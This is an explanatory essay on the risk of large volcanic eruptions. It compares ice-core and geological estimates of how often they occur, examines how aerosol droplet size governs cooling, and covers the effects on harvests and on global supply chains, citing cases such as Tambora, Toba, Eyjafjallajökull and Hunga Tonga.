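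Lin's doctoral thesis, *Global volcanism as seen in ice cores during the last glacial cycle* (2022), gives a higher chance of an eruption larger than Tambora, about 19 per cent a century, with an average wait of 434 years. Lin combined the Holocene, the warm period of roughly the past 11,700 years, with nine stretches of the last ice age in which the peaks at the two poles could be matched continuously. The earlier paper's list of 85 matched eruptions is probably incomplete, because they were a small share of all the peaks, much smaller than in the past 2,500 years. Two of the nine stretches in the thesis cover bursts of heavy volcanic activity, which raises its estimate, but they make up only about 1,500 of the 22,000 years.

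The 19 per cent also covers less than the thesis abstract suggests. Lin's calculation divides eruptions into classes, and 19 to 21 per cent is the chance per century of an eruption that releases more sulfur than Tambora but less than Rinjani did in 1257. Anything above Rinjani is in a separate class, with a 13 or 14 per cent chance. Adding the two rates gives an eruption above Tambora roughly every 270 to 280 years, or about a 30 per cent chance per century.

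That estimate is probably too high. The Holocene part of Lin's data comes from a reconstruction of more than 850 eruptions. According to the University of Saskatchewan's *Reconstructing volcanic eruptions to help scientists predict climate risks*, 26 of these released more sulfur than Tambora in 11,500 years, which is one every 440 years, or a 20 per cent chance per century. Lin counts 36 in the same period, presumably because the two teams put Tambora's sulfur at slightly different levels. Several eruptions released close to the same amount as Tambora, so a small change in its estimate can change the count considerably.

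### Whether sulfur can stand in for mass

According to the release, Cassidy and Mani's figure is for a magnitude 7 eruption. Magnitude measures erupted mass, but ice cores record sulfur, so using sulfur to estimate magnitude is reliable only if the two rise and fall together.

Alan Robock, a climate scientist and one of Newhall's co-authors, objected to a similar step during the open review of Lin and colleagues' paper. The draft abstract reported that the ice-core rates were 5.3 times higher than the geological rates for VEI 7 eruptions and 7 times higher for VEI 8. Robock pointed out that the VEI is not an index of sulfur emission and asked why anyone would use it to discuss effects on climate. The comparison is not in the published abstract but remains in the body of the paper, where the team justify it by a positive relationship between magma volume and sulfur release.

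Such a relationship exists but is loose. The table compares four eruptions with Tambora, using sulfate figures from Lin's thesis and, for Taupo, from Lin and colleagues. The erupted mass for Pinatubo, in the Philippines, is calculated from Mason and colleagues' statement that 10¹⁵ kilograms is about 150 times what the volcano erupted in 1991.

| Eruption | Mass relative to Tambora | Stratospheric sulfate relative to Tambora |
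|---|---|---|
| Pinatubo, 1991 | about 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Tambora, 1815 | 1 | 1 |
| Rinjani, 1257 | about 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Taupo, about 26,500 years ago | at least 10 | 4.5 |
| Toba, about 74,000 years ago | about 125 | 6.3 |

From Pinatubo to Toba, erupted mass grows nearly 2,000-fold but sulfate only about tenfold. The Toba row is less certain than the others because Lin chose its sulfate peak from several candidates, and nobody has found Toba's ash beside it. Sulfate still doesn't scale with mass if Toba is left out, since Pinatubo produced about two-thirds of Tambora's sulfate from a fifteenth of the mass. A somewhat more sulfur-rich eruption of Pinatubo's size would therefore rank above Tambora in the ice-core record but still be an M6 in the geological record.

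Smaller eruptions of this kind could account for the whole disagreement between the rock and ice-core rates. Rougier and colleagues' figures imply about 0.8 eruptions of M7 or more per thousand years, and about 8 between M6 and M7. If every M7 eruption releases at least as much sulfur as Tambora, and one in ten M6 eruptions does too, the ice would contain about 1.7 Tambora-sized sulfur peaks per thousand years, close to the 1.6 that Lin and colleagues counted. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and some M7 eruptions are probably poor in sulfur. Still, the ice-core rate can be double the rock rate even if Rougier and colleagues' estimate misses no M7 eruptions.

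It can be hard to judge an eruption's size from the sulfur it leaves in polar ice. Discover's *Another Mystery Volcanic Eruption Source Has Been Found* reports that the best guess for the source of a sulfur peak from around 1831 used to be a very small eruption of Ferdinandea, off Sicily, whose magma had passed through sediments rich in a sulfur-bearing mineral. New radiocarbon dates now point to Zavaritskii, in the Kuril Islands north of Japan, where they show that a caldera-forming eruption happened less than 300 years ago. Geologists had previously been able to date this large eruption, now thought to be less than two centuries old, only to the Holocene, which supports the researchers who suspect that the rock record is missing a great deal.

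Counting eruptions by the sulfur they release is the better guide to the risk of cold summers and lost harvests, because sulfur causes the cooling. The chance of an eruption with at least as much sulfur as Tambora's is about 15 to 20 per cent this century. Counting by erupted mass is better for the risk of ash on cities, ruined ports and pyroclastic flows, and the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more is about 8 per cent. The claim that there is "a one in six chance of a magnitude 7 eruption" wrongly applies the sulfur-based probability to eruptions defined by mass.

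Lin and colleagues found Taupo and two other eruptions with at least as large an effect on sunlight, a rate of about one every 14,000 years. This is close to Rougier's estimate of one M8 super-eruption every 17,000 years, but it does not confirm that estimate, because nobody knows which volcanoes produced the other two eruptions. Either could have been a sulfur-rich eruption well below M8.

### Why no eruption is overdue

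More than two centuries have passed since Tambora and about 26,500 years since Taupo, and news reports often describe large volcanoes as overdue. Papale's study of the waiting times between eruptions bears directly on that claim. He combined two databases into a list of 9,517 eruptions with a VEI, then kept only the recent period for each VEI class in which the running total rises at a nearly constant rate, which left 2,550 eruptions. In all nine classes, the waits fitted an exponential distribution, so the chance of waiting longer than t years is exp(−t/R), where R is the average wait. Short waits are the most common, and very long ones happen occasionally.

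An exponential wait has no memory. Suppose that s years have already passed without an eruption. The chance of waiting at least t years more is

exp(−(s + t)/R) / exp(−s/R) = exp(−t/R)

The time since the last large eruption does not change the chance of another. If Rougier and colleagues are right about M7 eruptions, the chance of one in the coming century is 8 per cent today, as it was in 1816, the year after Tambora erupted. A long quiet spell also does not mean that an eruption is overdue. With a return period of 17,000 years, a gap of 26,500 years or more since the last super-eruption would occur about one time in five.

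The waits between eruptions in Lin's ice-core data fit the exponential pattern less well. Several size classes failed a standard test of the fit, including the Tambora-to-Rinjani class in the longer dataset. Lin suggests that mismatched peaks or a real rise in activity as the ice age ended might be responsible. The waits still look roughly exponential, and Lin uses the same formula for the forecasts.

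For the world as a whole, the time since the last eruption doesn't affect the chance of another, because hundreds of volcanoes act more or less independently. A single volcano can behave differently, since its magma reservoir takes time to refill. Papale notes evidence that volcanoes with a blocked vent may erupt more violently after a longer rest, at least up to VEI 5. But he thinks it may never be possible to tell from the warning signs whether a coming eruption will be small or colossal, because the same processes seem to lead to both.

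A constant worldwide eruption rate is an assumption. In *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, Wolff and colleagues (2023) discuss how changes in sea level might alter the rate, as might the movement of tectonic plates over much longer times. The best-studied influence is the melting of ice sheets, which removes weight and can help magma form and rise. Lin and colleagues found that Greenland ice recorded eruptions 34 per cent more often as the last ice age ended than in the past 2,000 years, with an obvious increase in very large ones. Antarctic ice showed no such rise, so the extra eruptions were probably in the north, many of them in Iceland.

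Most of Rougier's data below M7.5 come from the past 2,000 years, long after that melting, so the estimate for M7 should describe present conditions fairly well. If today's warming raised the worldwide rate by the same 34 per cent, the chance of an M7 eruption in a century would rise from 8 to about 10.5 per cent. Counting sulfur instead of mass changes the estimate more.

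## Estimating how much an eruption would cool the climate and cut harvests

To estimate how many people an eruption would leave hungry, planners need to know more than how often eruptions release as much sulfur as Tambora did. They also need to estimate how much of the sulfur becomes droplets, how much the droplets dim the sun, and whether the resulting cold and drought reach farmland in the growing season. Researchers disagree most about the droplets. For an eruption like Toba's, published simulations range from about 17 °C of cooling to slight warming.

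### From sulfur gas to a poor harvest

A powerful eruption lifts sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it turns into droplets of sulfuric acid over several weeks. After an eruption near the equator, the droplets drift towards both poles and sink out of the stratosphere within a year or two, and rain soon washes them out of the air below. Until then they reflect sunlight and cool the surface. Land cools more than sea because water stores more heat.

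An eruption also reduces rainfall. McGraw and Polvani, in *How Volcanic Aerosols Globally Inhibit Precipitation*, attribute most of the loss to the colder surface. The aerosol droplets also absorb some of the heat rising from the ground and warm the air around them. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses into rain, so air already warmed by the droplets needs less rain to balance the heat it radiates away.

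Crops then face cold, dry weather and dimmer light. Scattered light can help plants because it reaches shaded leaves, and it increased photosynthesis after Pinatubo erupted in 1991. But the dimmer, more scattered light reduces yields of maize, soy, rice and wheat overall.

Erupted mass predicts these effects poorly, mainly because magmas differ so much in sulfur. *Modelling compounding global climate extremes following the Mazama eruption of Crater Lake* (van Dijk, Riede and colleagues, 2026) lists two Alaskan eruptions of VEI 6, Okmok in 43 BC and Katmai in 1912, but Okmok put about eight times as much sulfur into the stratosphere as Katmai. Mazama, the Oregon volcano that collapsed to form Crater Lake about 7,600 years ago, reached only M7.1, yet ice cores suggest that it injected about 320 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, nearly six times as much as Tambora. Lin's thesis gives a similar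 multiple of Tambora for Toba, which ejected a hundred times as much material as Mazama. The Mazama figure could be off by more than half in either direction, and the chemistry of the volcano's rocks gives a minimum only a fifth as large.

The height of the plume matters because gas that never reaches the stratosphere washes out quickly. Latitude and season help determine which hemisphere the droplets cover. Mazama lies at 43°N, and when van Dijk and colleagues simulated its eruption, the droplets stayed mostly in the Northern Hemisphere. Average cooling peaked at 1.8 °C in that hemisphere and 1.1 °C worldwide.

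Ash falls out of the air too soon to cool the following summer, but it can bury fields, poison water and break machinery over a wide area. Mazama's ash covered much of North America, and people seem to have abandoned parts of the Great Plains for a time. If Mazama erupted on that scale again, nearby American farmers would have to deal with the ash as well as the cold.

### What Tambora did

Tambora is the best eruption for calibration because it was large and recent enough for people to have recorded its consequences. *Radiative forcing by super-volcano eruptions* (Enger, Graversen and Theodorsen, 2024) uses an estimate of 56 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide for Tambora. Pinatubo released about 18 million tonnes, a third as much, although the ratio is nearer two-thirds in Lin's ice-core figures. Sulfur estimates are therefore uncertain by a factor of about two even for the best-studied eruptions.

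The cooling is uncertain too. McGraw and Polvani (2025), in *Do Climate Models Support Claims of Volcanic Global Catastrophes?*, compared three temperature reconstructions from tree rings and found that summers over northern land outside the tropics were generally no more than 1 °C colder after Tambora. One reconstruction shows 1.7 °C of cooling in 1816, but 1 °C of that appears before Tambora erupted, probably because another large eruption in 1809 had already stunted the trees. The often-quoted global drop of "about one degree" therefore fits northern summers better. In most of the simulations McGraw and Polvani examined, the rest of the world's land cooled about half as much.

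Central Europe had an exceptionally wet spring and summer in 1816. Harvests failed, grain prices soared, and famine and antisemitic riots followed. Flückiger, Brönnimann and colleagues (2017), in *Simulating crop yield losses in Switzerland*, attribute the weather only partly to the 1815 eruption of Tambora and note that it coincided with hard economic conditions. The Napoleonic Wars had ended only the year before. Some historians have also blamed Tambora for the first cholera pandemic, arguing that it caused a drought in Bengal, but weather records from the time show a normal monsoon.

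Estimates of the deaths near Tambora range from about 71,000 to 100,000. Deaths farther away are much harder to count because war, poverty and bad weather all contributed. Even if distant hunger and disease killed twice as many people as the eruption did locally, the total would be only 0.02 to 0.03 per cent of the billion people then alive. The threshold for a global catastrophe, one-tenth of the population, is hundreds of times higher. Tambora shows that an M7 eruption can cause regional famine, but anyone who expects one to cause a global catastrophe today has to argue that the modern world is far more fragile than the world of 1815.

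### Toba and the missing catastrophe

In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed that Toba's eruption caused cold so severe that it nearly wiped out humanity, creating a population bottleneck in which only the few ancestors of everyone alive today survived. Early climate modelling seemed to support him, with Robock and colleagues simulating 8 to 17 °C of global cooling in 2009. But in 2021 Black and colleagues used a model that calculates how sulfate droplets form and grow, and found less than 4 °C of cooling in the parts of Africa where people lived.

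The archaeology fits the milder result. Excavators have found continuous settlement through the Toba eruption in northern India and South Africa, and sediments from Lake Malawi show little change in the lake's life. *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?* (McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the evidence does not support claims of a catastrophe. Ice cores record a thousand-year cold period near the time of the eruption, but Toba probably did not cause it, because simulations suggest that its effects would have faded within a few decades.

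Evidence from a few sites cannot establish the world's average temperature. Black and colleagues suggested that the people who left these traces lived in places the eruption happened to spare. McGraw's team doubts this, because in most of its simulations northern India and Lake Malawi cooled at least as much as the world average. The lake's record is the most useful, since cooling of more than about 4 °C there would have killed off species that evidently survived. This is evidence against the coldest simulations, but it is consistent with anything from moderate cooling to moderate warming.

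The amount of sulfur modellers assume may also explain part of the disagreement. Most simulate Toba with 1,700 to 2,000 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, while estimates run from 70 to 6,600 million. If Toba released 6.3 times as much as Tambora, as Lin's thesis suggests, the total would be about 350 million tonnes. But McGraw and colleagues warn that ice-core estimates may be too low for the largest eruptions, because big droplets can fall out of the atmosphere before they reach the poles.

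### Why droplet size decides the answer

A droplet's reflecting area grows with the square of its radius, but its mass grows with the cube, so the same amount of sulfur has half the reflecting area if its droplets are twice as wide. Droplets also trap heat rising from the ground, and this effect depends much less on their size. At a radius of about 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), the warming cancels the cooling.

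After a larger eruption, more sulfur gas condenses on each droplet, and droplets collide and merge more often. McGraw and colleagues describe the growth with a simple rule:

R = 0.55 × (S/18)ᵏ

R is the droplets' peak area-weighted average radius in micrometres, and S is the sulfur dioxide in millions of tonnes. Pinatubo's values for R and S are 0.55 and 18. The exponent k must lie between 0 and 1/3. If all the extra sulfur forms new droplets, their size stays the same and k is 0. If it all collects on the same number of droplets as Pinatubo produced, each droplet's volume grows in proportion to the sulfur, so its radius grows with the cube root and k is 1/3.

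The team ran a climate model across this whole range, for eruptions from Pinatubo's size up to 2,000 million tonnes. For the largest, the outcome depends almost entirely on k:

| k | Radius in micrometres | Simulated effect on global temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | about 11 °C of cooling |
| 1/5 | 1.41 | strong cooling, too much for Lake Malawi |
| 1/4 | 1.79 | moderate cooling |
| 1/3 | 2.64 | about 2 °C of warming |

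Earlier models that calculate droplet growth produced radii from 0.75 to 1.87 micrometres for a Toba eruption of this size. When McGraw's team put each earlier study's sulfur and droplet size into their own model, they got nearly the same cooling as that study, even though the models, seasons and heights differed. They could not do this with the sulfur alone, so droplet size accounts for most of the disagreement between the cooling estimates.

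Nobody has measured droplets after an eruption larger than Pinatubo. To narrow the range, the team simulated Rinjani's 1257 eruption, which climate researchers usually call Samalas, with four droplet sizes. They compared the results with tree rings, which show that summers over northern land cooled by about 1 °C on average. Small droplets made the simulated summers far too cold. Only radii of roughly 0.86 to 1.22 micrometres, well above Pinatubo's, matched the tree rings.

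Researchers fitted droplet-growth curves to the Pinatubo and Rinjani eruptions and extended them to super-eruptions. On the central curve, cooling peaks at under 1 °C for an eruption of about 200 million tonnes, and larger amounts of sulfur cause less cooling. Most of the curves that fit give at most 1.5 °C of cooling. The coldest, which pairs the largest plausible droplets for Pinatubo with the smallest for Rinjani, reaches about 5 °C at 2,000 million tonnes. The researchers therefore consider cooling above 1.5 °C unlikely and above 5 °C highly unlikely.

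The limit's main weakness is that it relies on trees that grew after one eruption. Tree growth can carry over effects from earlier years, and beyond some point more cold may not reduce it further. If the trees understate the cold, the real droplets were smaller than the team infers, and every extrapolated figure should show more cooling. The warming result is even less certain. The simulations behind the table left out the faster fall of large droplets, and none of the models that calculate droplet growth produced droplets of 2 micrometres. In a NASA news release by Sally Younger, Luis Millán, an atmospheric scientist outside the team, calls for a full comparison of models and for laboratory work on particle size.

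### Later tests of the limit

Enger and colleagues used a different model, which calculates the droplets, to simulate eruptions of 26 to 3,000 million tonnes. They also found that cooling levels off as eruptions get larger. For eruptions around Pinatubo's size, each extra unit of optical depth (a measure of how much light the haze blocks) cuts the energy reaching the Earth by about 20 watts per square metre. This falls to about 10 watts at 400 million tonnes and about 5 at 1,629 million. But they put the maximum cooling at about 12 °C, compared with 1.5 °C for McGraw's team. Both groups attribute the disagreement between models to what happens to the sulfur after it reaches the stratosphere.

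Raiter, McGraw and Polvani (2025), in *Non-Linear and Distinct Responses of Temperature and Precipitation to Volcanic Eruptions*, simulated eruptions of six sizes, 20 times each. Cooling increased with eruption size but levelled off at about 1 °C for eruptions that released 80 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, not much more than Tambora did. Rainfall kept decreasing with eruption size up to the largest they simulated, 320 million tonnes. They suggest that drought, rather than cold, might be the worst climatic effect of a very large eruption.

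Raiter's result gives only weakly independent support for a low ceiling on cooling. Her team calculated droplet sizes with a widely used formula that assumes nearly the fastest possible growth, a k of about 1/3. Van Dijk and colleagues used the same tool for Mazama, so their global figure of 1.1 °C depends on the same assumption. With slower growth, both models would have simulated more cooling.

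Evidence from past climates favours the lower figures. McGraw and Polvani found that models usually cool northern summers more than tree rings suggest after the three most sulfur-rich eruptions of the past thousand years, in one case by more than 5 °C after 1257. *Top-of-atmosphere radiation over the last millennium reconstructed from proxies* (2025) puts the average peak global cooling after tropical eruptions of roughly Pinatubo's size or larger at 0.17 °C, and simulated cooling at three times that. But this reconstruction also relies on natural records such as tree rings, so it may share some of their faults.

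McGraw and Polvani are also sceptical about drought. When they simulated the 1257 eruption with droplets chosen to match the tree rings, up to 30 per cent of the world's land had a season with temperatures outside the range of the previous century. Rainfall went outside its usual range on far less land, and only equatorial Africa dried clearly. This is compatible with Raiter's result, because a fall in global rainfall may be hard to detect in any one place against normal year-to-year variation. The largest eruption in Raiter's study also released over two and a half times as much sulfur as Rinjani.

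For a super-eruption, a cooling range of 1 to 5 °C is easier to defend than any single figure. Cooling of 10 °C or more looks unlikely, since it conflicts with the evidence from Lake Malawi if Toba released as much sulfur as modellers assume. But if Toba released much less, the lake evidence is a poor guide to how much a more sulfur-rich super-eruption would cool the climate.

### How small is the tail risk?

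Vasco Grilo, who estimates and compares catastrophic risks, used the work of McGraw's team to argue that Ord and others have greatly exaggerated the risk. He put the yearly chance that a supervolcano causes human extinction at 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 30 trillion. He reached it by multiplying three numbers:

- a one in 74,000 chance each year of an eruption worse than Toba;
- a 0.25 per cent chance that droplets stay smaller than on the coldest of the team's curves, so that cooling passes 5 °C;
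- a one in a million chance that such cooling kills everyone.

Cassidy replied that he agreed an eruption alone is extremely unlikely to cause extinction, but disagreed with Grilo's method. He objected that Grilo had relied on one new paper, although models disagree widely and leave out processes such as the release of chlorine and water vapour. Tree rings also show more than 1.5 °C of cooling around AD 540, after an eruption much smaller than Toba's. A super-eruption may also release its sulfur in pulses over several years, which would form smaller droplets that cool more for the same amount of sulfur. Above all, Cassidy thinks an eruption could help bring down a civilisation already strained by war or inequality, and that nobody can meaningfully quantify how people would react.

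Grilo answered that he had used the 5 °C curve, not the 1.5 °C limit. He accepted that pulses might cause more cooling, but thought they would leave more time to adapt. Cassidy disagreed, because trade can absorb one sharp shock more easily than years of poor harvests. The tree-ring objection is weaker than it looks, because the 1.5 °C limit applies to the whole planet, while the rings record temperatures in northern summers, which cool more.

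Grilo's conclusion is better supported than his number. He got the 0.25 per cent chance of cooling beyond 5 °C by multiplying two 5 per cent guesses as if they were independent, and he based the one in a million chance of extinction after such cooling on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, not on any study of famine. If those chances were instead 10 per cent and one in a thousand, the risk would be 40,000 times higher, but still only about one in 7 million per century. Ord's one in 10,000 is not for extinction alone, so Grilo's figure cannot refute it. Grilo's calculation also doesn't address Cassidy's concern that millions or billions might go hungry.

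### What happens to crops

*Global Systemic Climate Shocks and Their Impacts on the International Food System* (Lynam, 2025), a doctoral thesis, gives the most direct estimate of how an eruption of Tambora's size would affect harvests today. It feeds climate simulations into statistical models of crop yields. Maize and rice yields fall most, with declines reaching "80% and 60% of historic lows". These percentages compare the declines with the worst harvests on record, and are not the share of each crop lost.

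Losses vary widely by region. In Lynam's results, eastern Asia and the tropical rice regions lose heavily, while North America and Europe gain slightly in maize, wheat and soybeans, especially between 30 and 40°N, where summers may now be warm enough for a cooler year to help. Van Dijk and colleagues simulated the growth of all plants, not crop yields, and found a similar pattern for a release nearly six times Tambora's. Growth increased in the American Midwest and the Near East, where summers became wetter, and fell sharply in parts of India and eastern Asia as the tropical rain belt moved south. Across the northern hemisphere, growth dropped by up to 10 per cent. They warn that drought and cold could strike parts of China, India and Russia at the same time, which a worldwide average would not show.

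Older estimates are much larger. One is based on the crops now grown in regions that had extreme weather after the 1783 Laki eruption in Iceland, and puts the potential loss at a year's food for 2.9 billion people. It counts all the exposed crops without estimating how much of them would die, and Cassidy thinks losses on this scale are probably too high. He still expects serious shortages, which would be worse if governments banned exports.

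Estimates of harvest losses from a super-eruption have to rely on nuclear winter research, in which crop models show maize yields falling steadily as cooling increases from 1 to 4 °C. Researchers have checked those models against real losses from heat, but not against cold on a global scale. Smoke from burning cities also differs from the sulfate an eruption produces, so the figures give only a rough idea of how much harvests would fall.

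### Checking a cooling figure

A planner should check which temperature a cooling figure describes before accepting it. The same Mazama simulations give 1.1 °C of cooling for the world in the coldest year, 1.8 °C for the northern hemisphere and more than 7 °C in the worst-hit region. The figure also depends on the comparison years. Tambora's cooling looks smaller when measured against the years just before 1815 than against the years before the 1809 eruption.

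The next thing to look up is the mass of sulfur released. Some papers report it as sulfur and others as sulfur dioxide, which weighs twice as much for the same amount of sulfur, so 28 million tonnes in one paper and 56 million in another can describe the same eruption. A simulation of "Toba" with 2,000 million tonnes is also a poor guide for planners to the typical super-eruption, which may release far less.

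If the modellers fixed the droplet size in advance, the cooling follows largely from their choice, so they should show results for other sizes. McGraw and colleagues recommend running at least k = 1/4 as well as the usual 1/3. If the model calculates the droplet size, it should also reproduce the observed effects of Pinatubo, and its result for the 1257 eruption should be compatible with the tree rings. A model that makes the summers after 1257 several degrees too cold will probably also exaggerate the cooling from a super-eruption.

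Harvest losses need to be estimated separately from peak cooling, because they also depend on how long the cold lasts and whether the rains fail. In simulations by Enger and colleagues, the haze cleared within about three years, but temperatures had not fully recovered after 20. Food stores that would last through one bad year might run out by the fourth.

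## Estimating how dependence on supply chains changes the damage

In 1816, a Swiss village whose harvest failed depended on grain that carts and boats could bring at a price it could afford. Today the same village could eat wheat from Argentina, as long as ports, ships, fuel supplies and payment systems keep working. Trade protects people against a failed harvest nearby but exposes them to breakdowns far away. An eruption of Tambora's size might therefore do more or less harm now than in 1815, and the answer may differ for economic losses and deaths.

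### Reasons to expect more harm

Since 1815, the population has grown eightfold and trade over fortyfold, which worries Cassidy and Mani. Each person therefore now depends on about five times as much trade.

Population growth has only a modest effect on a ranking. An eruption that killed the same share of humanity as Tambora probably did would kill about two million people today. That is eight times Tambora's toll but still far below a tenth of humanity, and only much greater vulnerability could raise it that high.

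Firms have made themselves more vulnerable by concentrating production and cutting stocks. *Impacts of Severe Natural Catastrophes on Financial Markets* (Mahalingam, Coburn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Thailand, which had about a quarter of the world's hard-drive factories when floods struck in 2011 and disrupted the whole computer industry. Many manufacturers also work "just in time", with parts arriving shortly before the assembly line needs them. *The Economic Impacts of Air Travel Restrictions Due to Volcanic Ash*, a 2010 report by Oxford Economics for Airbus, estimates that this practice helped British firms cut their stocks by more than 20 per cent relative to output over two decades. This saves firms a lot of money, but if deliveries stop, a factory with two days of parts has to halt production on the third day.

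### Reasons to expect less harm

Warnings have improved greatly. In Nautilus' *Are We Ready for the Next Massive Volcano?*, Cassidy says officials moved 25,000 people away from Merapi, in Java, before it erupted in 2010, and 20,000 from a Caribbean volcano the day before an explosive eruption in 2021. Volcanologists are much worse at predicting how large an eruption will be, so officials might evacuate far too small an area. Disasters of all kinds now cause about 0.1 per cent of the world's deaths in an average year. In their chapter on natural risks, Mani and colleagues cite evidence that societies are coping better with the smaller ones.

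The world has more spare food than it did in 1816, the year after Tambora erupted. Farmers feed roughly a third of the world's grain to animals, and people could eat much of it instead. Grain stocks would last the world nearly four months, although China holds about half of them. Many regions now grow a surplus, and in simulations of a Tambora-sized eruption, harvests rise in some of them and fall in others. Doctors can also now treat typhus and the other infections that killed many hungry people after 1816.

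Most of these protections rely on the networks that an eruption might break. Antibiotics have to reach the clinic, and surplus American maize can help Bangladesh only if ships can sail, sellers are willing to export and buyers can pay.

### Seven pinch points

The best-known argument that dependence on supply chains has raised volcanic risk comes from Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk From Low Magnitude Volcanic Eruptions*, a reprint of a 2021 article. Most research on volcanic catastrophe has focused on eruptions of VEI 7 and 8, on the assumption that larger eruptions are more likely to cause a global disaster. The article calls this relationship a symmetry and argues that globalisation has upset it. Shipping lanes, undersea cables, air routes and factories now cluster near some active volcanoes, so an eruption too small to cool the climate could still cause harm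 worldwide.

The argument is that a small eruption could set off a chain of disruptions. Ash from a modest eruption near Taipei, for example, might close the port and cut the power supply. Chip factories would stop, car and electronics makers abroad would run out of chips, and financial markets would fall. Other chains start with hot avalanches, mudflows or tsunamis. None of these requires much sulfur. A VEI 3 eruption may produce only a ten-thousandth as much ash as the smallest VEI 7, but even thin ash can ground aircraft, and a single undersea landslide can cut several cables. Smaller eruptions are also far more common. Rougier's team estimates that eruptions of M5 or more happen about 85 times as often as those of M7 or more.

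"Global Catastrophic Risk from Lower Magnitude Volcanic Eruptions" identifies places where at least one critical system runs close to volcanoes capable of eruptions of VEI 3 to 6. It focuses on the seven places whose systems were judged most important, such as busy shipping passages with no easy alternative route.

| Pinch point | What passes through or depends on it | Possible disruption |
|---|---|---|
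| Taiwan | TSMC, which makes over 90 per cent of the most advanced chips | Ash from the Tatun volcanoes closes the port or cuts power |
| China–North Korea border | Busy air routes from Seoul to Osaka and Tokyo; shipping in the Sea of Japan | Ash from Changbaishan |
| Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines | A major shipping passage and at least 17 cables | Ash, undersea landslides, tsunamis |
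| Strait of Malacca | About 40 per cent of world trade; the air hubs of Singapore and Kuala Lumpur | Ash from Indonesian volcanoes |
| Mediterranean | Shipping through the Suez Canal; cables from Europe to Africa and Asia | Tsunami from a volcano such as Santorini; ash over Europe |
| North Atlantic | Flights between London and New York, with over three million seats a year | Ash from Iceland |
| Pacific Northwest | Seattle's airports and seaports, about 2.5 per cent of US traffic | Mudflows from Mount Rainier; ash |

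The list is a set of expert judgements that were not scored on a common scale. The Strait of Malacca carries 40 per cent of world trade, while the ports near Mount Rainier handle 2.5 per cent of one country's traffic, so it is unclear what threshold would include both. The list also includes no probability that an eruption would strike any of the seven places, or that a local failure would spread.

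Taiwan is the most worrying case if we consider only dependence. Ships and aircraft can usually take another route, but no other company could replace most of TSMC's output, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Yet Tatun is one of the quietest volcanoes on the list. Geologists long thought its main activity ended about 200,000 years ago, and the evidence that it remains active comes largely from small earthquakes. The Icelandic volcanoes erupt far more often but mainly threaten flights.

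Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021) claim in their title that smaller eruptions pose a global catastrophic risk, but they define the term loosely, as events that "might inflict damage to human welfare on a global scale". A recession could meet that definition. They don't explain how a smaller eruption could kill 800 million people. When the article was first published, Mani said that smaller eruptions interacting with critical systems were more probable than colossal ones destroying the world. She is right that smaller eruptions are more probable, but whether they are more likely to cause a catastrophe depends on how often one sets off a very large failure, which nobody has estimated.

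### Two eruptions that tested the argument

The main example is the eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in April 2010, which led European authorities to close much of their airspace for about a week. IATA's briefing *The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull's Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010) reports over 100,000 cancelled flights. At the peak, 29 per cent of the world's scheduled passenger capacity was grounded. Airlines lost about $1.7 billion in revenue.

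In its report for Airbus, Oxford Economics estimated that the world lost $4.7 billion of output in the first week and a total of $5.0 billion by late May. The first week's loss was 0.4 per cent of a week's world output, or less than 0.01 per cent of a year's. BMW and Nissan paused some car production because they ran short of parts that normally came by air, such as pressure sensors, but Oxford Economics expected no significant losses once flights resumed.

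People offset much of the loss by adapting. Passengers who could not travel would have spent $4.2 billion at their destinations, but the net loss was $1.6 billion because stranded travellers spent money where they were and others holidayed at home or postponed their trips. Airport hotels in Brussels and Frankfurt more than doubled their revenue per room. People who could not adapt did worse. Kenyan growers of flowers, fruit and vegetables lost an estimated $3 million a day and temporarily laid off thousands of workers. The Middle East and Africa lost 1.8 per cent of a week's output, compared with 0.7 per cent in Europe, where the ash was.

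Mani, Tzachor and Cole contrast the $5 billion loss from the ash over Europe with about $374 million for Pinatubo in 1991, an eruption they call 100 times greater. By mass it was only about 14 times greater. The $374 million also covers damage to crops, buildings and infrastructure in the Philippines, while the $5 billion is lost output worldwide, including knock-on effects. Even with these corrections, the smaller eruption caused the larger economic loss. Pinatubo was worse in deaths, since it killed hundreds of people and the ash over Europe killed nobody.

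At the 2010 rate of $4.7 billion a week, closed airspace would take about 40 years to cause $10 trillion in losses, the economic threshold for a global catastrophe in Bostrom and Ćirković's book. Losses would not grow steadily, because stocks run out and firms find other routes. But in 2020 airlines grounded most of their passenger flights worldwide for months, a far larger interruption than in 2010, and food and fuel kept moving, mostly by sea.

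The January 2022 eruption of Hunga Tonga–Hunga Haʻapai is a better test of what happens when an eruption cuts several systems at once. It broke Tonga's undersea cables and left the country almost unreachable, so nobody abroad knew whether hundreds or thousands had died. Cassidy told Nautilus that a relief plane from New Zealand could not land for four days, until people had cleared ash from the runway. A repair ship took about five weeks to restore the international cable, and the World Bank put the damage at about $90 million, or 18.5 per cent of Tonga's annual output. The eruption was a national disaster for Tonga but barely affected the world economy, because few supply chains pass through the islands.

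An earthquake off Taiwan in 2006 comes closer to a pinch-point failure. It set off undersea landslides that cut nine cables in the Luzon Strait, and Hong Kong lost up to 80 per cent of its communications capacity. Eleven ships needed 49 days to finish the repairs. Mani and colleagues rightly use the case to show how exposed the strait is, but it also shows that operators could repair a serious failure within two months.

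### Export bans and other recent shocks

A food shortage can grow much worse when governments restrict crop exports. Rice is a clear example, because only about a tenth of the harvest is traded internationally and a few countries supply most of that. In 2007 and 2008 India and Vietnam restricted exports, importers such as the Philippines rushed to buy, and the world price roughly tripled in a few months even though harvests were good. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson later attributed about 45 per cent of the rise in rice prices between 2006 and 2008 to governments shielding their own markets.

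Governments did the same in the next crisis. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, India banned most wheat exports and Indonesia stopped exporting palm oil for about three weeks. In July 2023 India, the source of about 40 per cent of the rice on the world market, banned exports of ordinary white rice. Rice prices rose to their highest in about 15 years, and India lifted the ban in September 2024.

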